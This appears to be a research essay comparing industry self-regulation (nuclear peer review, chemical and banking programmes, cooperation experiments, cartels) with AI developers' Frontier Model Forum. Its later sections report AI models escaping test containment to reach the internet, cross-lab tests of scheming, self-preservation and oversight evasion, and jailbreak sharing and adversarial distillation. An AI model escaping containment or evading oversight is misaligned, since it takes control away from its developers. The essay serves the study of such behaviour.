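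The system has also failed. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio and wanted the plant to close for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner negotiated a delay until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the reactor's cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. Evidently, an outside authority can also give way when restraint would cost a company money.

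### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of chemical companies was already falling, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of them dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association began requiring its members to take part in a programme called Responsible Care.

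Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on how much pollution a company could emit. The pollution code required continuing reductions but did not specify their size, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress without outside checks. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

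*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. The data came from legally required reports of toxic emissions and covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A firm counted as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

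Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Both groups improved, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But non-members began improving faster after the program started, while members continued at about their old pace.

Members may have differed from other firms in ways that the data didn't capture. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped, and weaker reason to think that it did harm.

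Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* accounted more carefully for who chose to join. It looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes easier for the whole company. A Dow plant in Louisiana is then more likely to be in the programme, even though it faces no local pressure itself. If plants that are in the programme for reasons like this pollute less than similar plants outside it, the programme is probably the cause.

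In the final version of the study, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions. An earlier version had found no average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few, which suggests that the size of the estimate depends on the method. The estimate would also be misleading if companies applied lessons from one plant at another, for example if Dow's engineers used in Louisiana what they had learned in New Jersey. But neither version found that the programme had reduced the average member's pollution.

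Selection could also explain any gap in safety scores between the Frontier Model Forum's members and other AI developers. A forum that admits only companies with published safety policies will have members with better policies, even if membership doesn't change what those companies do.

### Free-riding on a shared label

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three ways a self-regulation programme can go wrong. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones. Members may relax after joining, because the label protects them from criticism. Each member may also leave the expensive work to the others, since they all share the benefit of a good reputation.

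Suppose a chemical company could spend $10 million on cleaner equipment, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation would be worth $16 million. If 160 members share that benefit equally, the company gets back only $100,000, so it doesn't spend the money. In a forum of six it would get back about $2.7 million, which is still less than the $10 million it would spend. Jennifer Nash points out that firms can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits without joining it.

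King and Lenox found signs of the first problem. In 1990, members polluted more than other firms of their size and type. The shared label also made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, by turning public attention towards companies without the label. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a harsher account by Michael Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort meant to keep regulators away. If he is right, the threat of regulation produced a forum that served mainly to remove that threat.

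The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

The same programme could plausibly prevent accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its workers, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to use the advice. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and reducing them can cost the company money. On this reading, Responsible Care got companies to share safety advice but did not get them to restrain their emissions.

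### What certification changed

Critics had long asked for outside checks. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified collective action problems in Responsible Care and argued for a tripartite approach instead of industry self-regulation. The American association began to change the programme in the early 2000s. Its spokesman answered Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside body.

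Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

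One likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, not whether it had cut its emissions to a given level, so a company could pass while polluting as much as before. INPO's inspectors watched how people ran the plant, and a regulator and an insurer could act on what they found. The Frontier Model Forum's entry condition on safety reviews has the same weakness as the certification.

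### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance demanded more of its members than Responsible Care, which let them decide how much to give up. The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative launched the alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks, and it later grew to more than 140. Each bank promised to cut the emissions linked to its lending and investment to net zero by 2050, in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. It had 18 months to set its first targets for 2030 or earlier, and 36 months to cover most of a list of high-emission sectors that included coal, oil and gas. It then had to report its progress every year, but the alliance could not fine it for missing its targets.

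Members resisted when the rules seemed likely to become costly. The alliance's parent body had adopted the criteria of Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, which in 2022 took a stricter position on new fossil fuel projects. Several large American banks reportedly considered leaving, and that October the parent body stopped requiring its members to meet the campaign's criteria. But GLS, a small German bank, left in 2023 because other members were still financing new oil and gas projects.

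Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, and the rest of the six largest American banks followed within five weeks. Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to let banks aim to limit warming to "well below" 2°C instead of 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance closed in October.

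The timing suggests that American politics mattered a great deal, since the rush to leave began a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Republican officials had accused the banks of boycotting oil companies and had threatened them with investigations, lost state business and competition lawsuits. But banks had already been looking for a way out of the stricter rules in 2022, when Joe Biden was president. High energy prices had also made lending to oil and gas companies more attractive, and the 2030 targets were getting closer. Once the largest members had left, the others had little reason to stay, because they were in a stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do the same.

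The departures may have changed the banks' lending very little. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez used European loan records to compare banks with and without net-zero commitments ("Business as Usual", 2024). The committed banks did not cut credit to the sectors they had targeted, and their borrowers were no more likely to reduce emissions. Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró had earlier found that banks with commitments under a different scheme did lend less to high-emission firms. An outside body assessed each bank's targets under that scheme, although the banks that chose it may also have already been keener to cut such lending.

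The shadow of hierarchy in Scharpf and Héritier's theory can strengthen a forum or make membership a liability, depending on whether the outside authority supports or opposes the forum. European supervisors expected banks to manage climate risks, and European banks mostly stayed longer. In the United States, politicians threatened to punish banks for belonging.

### Whether AI developers are hostages of each other

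Sceptics could reply that INPO worked because nuclear power is a special case. Taylor and Wolak note that countries can produce electricity in other ways, so they may abandon every reactor after an accident. Each utility therefore had a strong reason to police the others. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where firms can expect the government to keep the industry going because the economy depends on it.

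However, companies outside nuclear power also suffer from each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company harmed others, and that this harm grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. Chemical companies therefore also depended on each other's safety to some extent, yet Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution. Reassuring the public may have been enough for them. A common fate gives firms a reason to set up a forum, but they also need some way to deal with members that neglect its rules.

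Trout, who works at a company that insures AI, thinks a catastrophe caused by one developer would hurt the others too. Customers can compare how often rival chatbots make mistakes, so a developer with an unreliable product may simply lose business to the others. But customers cannot easily compare the risk of a rare disaster, and after an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the public might turn against the whole industry. Governments, however, increasingly regard AI as vital to security and the economy, and may protect it as they protected the banks. Trout observes that expecting a backlash and expecting a rescue partly exclude each other, because the more a developer expects a rescue, the less it has to fear from a rival's accident.

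Utilities also had less to gain from taking risks. Regulators set the price of most of their electricity, and utilities rarely competed for the same customers. Taylor and Wolak worried that the newer electricity markets were changing this. Running a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour, and the usual market price was $50–60, but in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40,000 an hour above its running costs, while at $3,000 it earns almost $3 million. At that price, an owner might keep running a reactor that it would otherwise have shut down over safety doubts. An AI developer with the best model on the market has a similar incentive, possibly for months rather than hours.

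INPO also includes every American nuclear operator, whereas the Frontier Model Forum does not include xAI or the Chinese developers. An accident at any of these developers could still damage the Forum's members. Nuclear operators had the same problem with foreign plants. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a world association that arranges peer reviews across borders. No world regulator backs the association, but its members answer to national regulators.

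Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the start of an INPO for AI, but says it has "a very long way to go". Even well-intentioned developers could cause a disaster. If several of them judge separately whether a model is safe, the one that most underestimates the danger will release first. This is called the unilateralist's curse. The forum could reduce the problem by having members compare their judgements before anyone releases a model.

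Trout also doubts that making companies share the cost of a disaster afterwards would be enough. From 1975 American law required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant caused very large losses, but the utilities created no effective system for policing each other until after Three Mile Island. Trout would therefore require AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer could charge careless members more, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. But insurers have little experience from which to price such risks, and Trout's employer could benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

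*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a reward instead. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, and would presumably lose that protection if they lost the certificate. Several bodies would compete, which might produce better methods but could also let developers look for the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this and would have the government oversee the certifiers.

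The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September 2026 has less outside authority behind it so far. It is modelled on FINRA, which can discipline brokers because American law requires most firms that trade with the public to belong, and a federal agency reviews its rules and penalties. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The US government put pressure on AI companies during 2026, but general pressure doesn't give a standards body that authority. A developer that disliked the body's rules could leave and continue to sell its models, unless a law, an insurer or large customers made membership necessary.

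## Whether talk without penalties changes behaviour: experiments and price cartels

A forum with no law, insurer or large customer behind it relies on what its members say to each other. The four views differ on how much talk alone can achieve. Experimenters can test this by letting people talk and then leaving them free to break their promises.

### When a promise is believable

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Whether such a message is believable depends on what the sender would gain by lying. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) rejected two assumptions common among economists, that cheap talk generally leads people to an efficient outcome and that nobody should ever believe it.

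Suppose one developer tells the other that it will wait the eight weeks. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that developer benefits if its rival waits, whether it plans to release early itself (5 points instead of 1) or to wait (3 points instead of 0). It would make the same promise either way, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. Even a rival that believed it would do better to release early.

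In the stag hunt, releasing alone brings only 2 points, so a developer that promises to wait does best by keeping its promise if its rival believes it and waits too. Joseph Farrell called such a promise self-committing and thought people should believe it. The game theorist Robert Aumann disagreed, because a developer too nervous to wait would make the same promise. It would still want its rival to wait, since releasing alone brings 2 points and releasing together brings 1. As Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games*, Aumann thought a promise must also be self-signalling, meaning that the sender wants others to believe it only if it is true.

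Aumann's objection would not apply if releasing alone were worth less than releasing together. Suppose the public blames a lone early releaser so severely that the developer gets only 0.5 points. A developer that planned to release would then prefer its rival to release too, so it would have no reason to promise to wait.

Aumann's own example was a stag hunt in which two players get 9 points each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player should therefore hunt the stag only if more than 87.5% sure that the other player will too. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's claim in a laboratory. Most players who sent a message before choosing said they would hunt the stag and then did so, and their partners mostly believed them. Messages worked less well when senders had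 to choose their move before sending them.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared talk with seeing what an opponent had done in the previous round. Both led to more cooperation than no information, and which worked better depended on the game. A forum could offer both by having members make promises and then publishing what each member did.

### The shared-resource experiments

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this on a common-pool resource, which, like a fishery, is open to many people and depleted by each user for the others.

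Eight people played 20 to 30 rounds. In each round, every player divided 10 tokens, or 25 in another version, between two markets. The first market paid 5 credits per token. The second was the shared resource, which returned 23X − 0.25X² credits if the group put in X tokens. The players shared this return in proportion to the tokens each had put in. The group therefore earned 18X − 0.25X² credits more than if it had put those tokens in the first market.

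This gain peaks at 324 credits, when the players put in 36 tokens in total. But if each player considers only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens. The total is then 64 tokens, and the gain falls to 128 credits, just under 40% of the maximum.

If the players agree to put in 4.5 tokens each, 36 in total, each gains about 41 credits. A player with 25 tokens who secretly puts in 20 gains about 103 and cuts everyone else's gain to 23. A player with only 10 tokens can gain at most 76 by cheating, which cuts everyone else's gain to 34. Cheating is therefore more tempting and more damaging in the 25-token game.

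In the versions with talk, players left their terminals, sat facing each other and discussed what to do. They then returned to their terminals to choose privately, and nobody enforced what they had agreed. They learned the group's total but not who had cheated. In the versions with penalties, players could see each player's choices, identified by a computer number, and pay a fee to fine that player.

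Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the share of the possible gain that groups achieved in the 25-token game:

| Condition | Share of possible gain | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no penalties | 21% | 21% |
| One talk | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Penalties alone | 37% | 9% |
| One talk, with penalties the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
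| Talk, with penalties the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Talk before every round more than tripled the gain. Penalties without talk left groups worse off than no penalties, because players fined each other too often. Some apparently took revenge on people they suspected of having fined them. After subtracting fees and fines, groups that talked once and had penalties imposed on them did slightly worse than groups that talked repeatedly without penalties.

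Groups that chose their own penalties did best, and their members broke agreements 4% of the time, compared with 13% when groups had repeated talk alone. Some of this difference may be a selection effect. Six groups had the chance to adopt penalties, and the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. The two that declined achieved 56% of the possible gain and broke their agreements 42% of the time.

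Players decided whom to fine, so the fines resemble retaliation, but the experimenters collected them and nobody could refuse to pay. The Frontier Model Forum has nobody who can collect fines this way, so its closest match is the condition with repeated talk alone. In the 10-token game, where cheating was only modestly profitable, groups in that condition achieved 99% of the possible gain, compared with 34% without talk. They fell well short of the full gain when cheating was more profitable.

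The talks did more than help players find the best plan. In a similar game, Moir (1995) told players which joint strategy would earn the most, and their behaviour changed for only one round. Players who could talk also made explicit promises. When the total came out too high, they scolded the cheat without knowing who it was, and the cheat often went back to the agreed amount. The forum's issue briefs on good practice are closer to Moir's announcement than to these talks. Members would come closer to the successful talks if they made specific promises about their next models and met after each release to discuss who had kept them.

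*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment with a more realistic task, in which researchers including Ostrom had players move figures around a screen to collect tokens. Talk again did better than penalties.

### What the reviews found

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments. According to Ostrom's 1998 summary of the review, face-to-face talk raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in games played once and by about 40 points in repeated games. If players were purely selfish, talk should have had no effect in the games played once.

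Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found that talk raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. A typical player who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of players who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. If companies respond in the same way, meetings should raise cooperation more than exchanging documents.

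Talk helped larger groups more than smaller ones, possibly because larger groups cooperate so little without it that they have more room to improve. Each extra developer still makes it less likely that all of them will wait. Balliet found no significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it. Ostrom and her colleagues did find one, and their comparison is more direct because all their groups played the same game.

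*Reward, punishment, and cooperation* combined 187 estimates and found that penalties raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51. Talk therefore appears to raise cooperation at least as much as penalties do, although the two reviews cover different experiments. Whether a central authority or the players administered the penalties and rewards made no significant difference. If that held for companies, a forum would not necessarily need a regulator to make penalties work, but it would still need a way to collect them.

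Penalties may also work better among people who already trust each other. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that penalties raised cooperation more where trust was high. This is consistent with Ostrom's result that penalties helped much more after players had talked.

It is less clear why people keep promises that cost them money. One explanation is that talk makes players feel part of a group. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues instead that talk activates social norms, such as the norm of keeping one's word. Either could affect executives who meet regularly, but they also have duties to investors and may regard breaking a promise as part of the job.

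### What a longer future adds

Experimenters cannot run a game forever, but they can decide at random after each round whether to play another. An 80% chance of continuing has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that players cheated less when they expected a longer game, by about as much as theory predicts.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that when the expected future was too short to make cooperation worthwhile, players cooperated less as they gained experience. They later pooled many such experiments in a review, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018). Cooperation was more common when the expected future was long enough to make it worthwhile, but that alone did not lead most players to cooperate. Cooperation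 became common only when it was a good choice even for players who seriously doubted their partners.

In the developers' repeated game, a developer with a discount factor of 0.55, just above the minimum, must be about 69% sure its rival will wait. The experiments suggest that such developers would often fail to cooperate. A forum may be most useful in this case, because talk can make developers more confident in each other than the payoffs alone would.

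### How price cartels last

Companies that fix prices face the same prisoner's dilemma as students in experiments, but with far more money at stake. They all profit from a high price, but each can gain more by secretly undercutting the others. Courts won't enforce their agreement, because price-fixing is illegal.

Many economists, following George Stigler, assumed that such temptations would undermine cartels. *What determines cartel success?*, a review of the evidence by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels last about five years on average. The average is misleading because many collapse quickly while others survive for a decade or more. In a later sample by the same economists, international cartels took eight years on average to break up, according to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*. Researchers mostly study cartels the authorities have caught, so they miss those that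 fell apart unnoticed and those nobody has discovered.

Levenstein and Suslow found that the biggest challenges for cartels were new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions changed, though cheating sometimes ended a cartel too. Price wars often began as disputes over new terms. In successful cartels, executives often settled the main policy and left more junior managers to monitor it and work out the details.

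In the later sample, 79% of the cartels exchanged sales figures to detect cheating, and about a third arranged payments between members. The makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, did both in the early 1990s. They reported their monthly sales to one member, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to buy from those that had sold less. A company that exceeded its share by mistake could then compensate the others without starting a price war.

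*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of that sample, found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. The threat of retaliation may still be useful. A threat that works deters cheating, so nobody has to carry it out, and members may retaliate mainly in cartels that are already failing.

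Changes in how much individual firms valued the future affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. An AI company that urgently needs revenue to pay for computing power may likewise be a poor partner in a slowdown, even if its rivals are patient.

### Sharing a profit and sharing a cost

Members of a cartel profit from cooperating, while members of a forum that asks for restraint usually bear a cost. Suppose an eight-week delay would cost each of six developers $300 million and lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost each developer $20 billion and the public $500 billion. The delay would then reduce the public's expected loss by $5 billion but each developer's by only $200 million, which is less than the developer would lose by delaying. If the developers count only their own money, they have no reason to agree to the delay,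 even if they trust each other completely.

The developers are now better off if they all release, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Retaliation cannot sustain the agreement, because it would mean a return to early releases, which they prefer. Talk might still help if it led them to care more about the public's losses, or to conclude that the disaster was more likely than they had thought. If the delay lowered the risk by two percentage points instead of one, each developer would gain $400 million and the agreement would be worth making.

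A cartel can also compensate members out of its profits. A developer with the best model may lose far more by waiting than one with nothing ready, and the others would have to compensate it with their own money. Cartel members see the higher price in their accounts every month, whereas developers can't observe a disaster that a safety delay prevented, so they may come to doubt that the delay was necessary.

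A safety forum does have one advantage over a cartel, because it can operate openly. AI developers can hire outside evaluators and publish the findings, while cartel members have to hide their records from the authorities.

### From students and cartels to AI developers

The experiments are good evidence that talk changes what people do, even when they could earn more by ignoring it. The effect is not limited to students. *Long and short term determinants of water user cooperation* tested farmers in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan and found that face-to-face talk increased cooperation while outside regulation reduced it.

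However, the experiments probably overstate what an AI forum could achieve. Ostrom's players earned between $15 and $25 in a session, had equal resources and knew exactly how much the group would gain from cooperating. AI developers have unequal models and disagree about how dangerous those models are. In the 25-token game, a single player out of the eight could do serious damage by cheating, and a developer that pulled far ahead could do more damage than that.

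Cartels are better evidence about companies with a lot to lose, but many sold chemicals or other standard goods that changed little from year to year. AI developers face frequent changes in technology and new competitors, the conditions cartels find hardest to survive. Developers also have fewer chances to build trust. A cartel that checks sales every month has 60 rounds in five years, while developers that release a major model every six months have ten.

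In the laboratory experiments, the people who talked also made the decisions, and in successful cartels the executives often settled policy themselves. Regular meetings between chief executives would be closer to those conditions than meetings of the policy staff on the Frontier Model Forum's board.

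## What AI developers tell each other

Members of the Frontier Model Forum mainly exchange warnings about attacks on their models and about what the models can do, whereas players in Ostrom's experiments talked about what each would do next. Some of these warnings do the sender almost no harm, while others embarrass it or help its rivals, so which warnings developers share gives some idea of what they will give up for one another.

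### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the member firms signed an information-sharing agreement. The forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It had also tested the idea on a small scale by alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports.

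The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak. A threat is an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it, and a warning might describe the attackers or their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

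Suppose one member finds a jailbreak that gets models to explain how to make a nerve agent. This counts as a vulnerability, so the member may send it to the others through the forum's confidential channel. The forum's public accounts leave out who decides whether an item is worth sending, how soon it should be sent and whether the forum's staff see it on the way.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways a recipient may use shared information, all to do with safety or security. A recipient could use a shared jailbreak to repair its own safeguards, design tests or generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make a better product. That rule must be hard to police, because an engineer who has learned something from a rival cannot forget it when working on something else.

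The forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. Some legal doubt evidently remains, because Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. A company that is unsure what it may legally share will probably share less.

Members have a lot of discretion over what they share. The forum calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" them to share. Its descriptions mention no event that members must report, no deadline and no penalty for not sharing.

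### What outsiders can check

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. It planned a pilot with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier developers.

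The update contains no figures, and an outsider cannot tell how many items members exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, or whether anybody fixed a model as a result. In May the Frontier Model Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. As of early September, its list of publications included no later report on the subject.

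The forum can reasonably keep the contents of warnings secret, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. But it could publish the number of warnings in each category, the typical time between finding a flaw and reporting it, and the share of jailbreaks that still worked on other members' models a month later. These figures would not help an attacker much, and they would make it harder for a member to take credit for sharing while sending nothing.

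The May brief is more useful for distinguishing information sharing from incident response and incident reporting. If an AI agent escapes from the computer system where its developer is testing it, incident response is the urgent work of cutting off the agent's access and repairing the damage. Incident reporting is formally notifying a public authority, usually because a law requires it for events above some threshold. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of lessons, such as telling other developers how the agent got out so that they can check their own systems.

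A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might contain the agent within an hour, file the required notice and never tell a competitor. The forum expects voluntary sharing to work better than mandatory reporting for near misses and minor incidents, but concedes that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage.

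### Why some warnings travel more easily than others

Economists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. In the late 1990s the US government began encouraging private companies to share information about computer security, and in 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled what would happen if they did. In their model, each of two firms spends money on its own security and learns from what the other shares. Sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security for less money, so both can gain.

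But each firm also spends less on security once it can rely on the other's work, so total security may rise or fall. Each does best if it receives information and sends none, so Gordon and his co-authors expected firms to break an agreement to share unless they had some further incentive to keep it.

The strength of this temptation depends on what the information is about. Suppose there are six developers, and each item one of them could send is worth $10 million to each of the other five. The remaining figures, in millions of dollars, show how sending the item affects the sender.

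| Item | Direct benefit to sender | Cost to sender | Net, if rivals send nothing back | Net, if each rival sends one back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a common attacker | 8 | 1 | +7 | +57 |
| Account of its own failure | 0 | 5 | −5 | +45 |
| News of its own model's abilities | 0 | 60 | −60 | −10 |

The developer will send the warning about an attacker even if it gets nothing in return, because it benefits when its rivals fend off the same people. It will describe its own failure only if this leads the others to describe theirs. If the others stopped sharing reports as soon as it did, a discount factor of only 0.1 would be enough to keep it sharing. But rivals cannot see a failure that a company has kept to itself. They may assume that a silent company has been lucky and had no failures, and a company that is never caught gets $50 million a year by staying silent, compared with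 $45 million by sharing.

A company that shares news of a model's abilities does even worse, losing $10 million on the exchange even if every rival reciprocates. The public might benefit enough to justify the warning, but the company does not receive that benefit.

The figures are invented, and a real item may fit more than one row. Competition doesn't always discourage sharing. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose concluded in 2005, using a different model, that sharing security information is worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes. Still, the order in the table matches what AI developers have visibly done.

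### A common enemy

In April 2026 it emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to help each other detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means prompting one AI model to produce outputs that can be used to train another (Toner, 2026). Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The three firms wanted to stop competitors, especially Chinese ones, from distilling their models without permission.

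The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives a safety reason for this. A copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases it for anyone to download, people who want help with a cyberattack no longer have to get past the original developer's defences.

The labs also have a lot of money at stake. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites a person familiar with US officials' estimates, who said unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* treats the effort mainly as a defence of the companies' pricing power, and notes that Pinterest and Airbnb had tried Chinese models partly because they cost less to run.

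A company that warns its rivals about a network of suspicious accounts gives up almost nothing. It also protects itself, because a copier that one developer blocks can move to another and produce a cheap model that takes customers from all of them. The episode shows that the forum's channel works well enough for competitors to use it. But because safety and profit both favoured sharing here, it is weak evidence that developers would share information when doing so hurt them.

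Most jailbreaks probably belong in the same row of the table, since the same trick often works on several companies' models. When a company shares a jailbreak that works only on its own model, it is closer to admitting a flaw in its own product. The forum has not said how many of the jailbreaks in its members' collections worked only on the sender's model.

### Letting a rival look for flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic went somewhat further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published their results on the same day in August. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*, they aimed to find problems that each company's own tests might have missed.

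*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of an exercise in which the two companies tested each other's models. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help people do harm, report wrongdoing on their own initiative or act to preserve themselves, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. According to LLMBase (2025), the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, false statements, scheming and whether they prioritized the right instructions when instructions conflicted. Both companies relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards.

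Neither company's models were clearly better. Anthropic's team found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at choosing which instructions to follow. On one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) noted that reasoning models from both companies resisted jailbreaks, but GPT-4.1 was easier to trick.

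Each company took a risk by letting a competitor publish its models' faults, and Anthropic publicly credited a rival with results as good as its own. But every model in the exercise was already on sale, so neither company learned much about what the other would release next. OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, and could say that it improved on several of the weaknesses. The exercise would have been a much stronger sign of trust if it had covered unreleased models, with each company free to publish before the other's launch.

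The cooperation was narrow. Wired reported the same month that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said access for safety testing would continue. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it.

### The agents that escaped in 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers had a strong reason to warn each other about their own failures. On 26 May, AI models that OpenAI was testing used a software flaw to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

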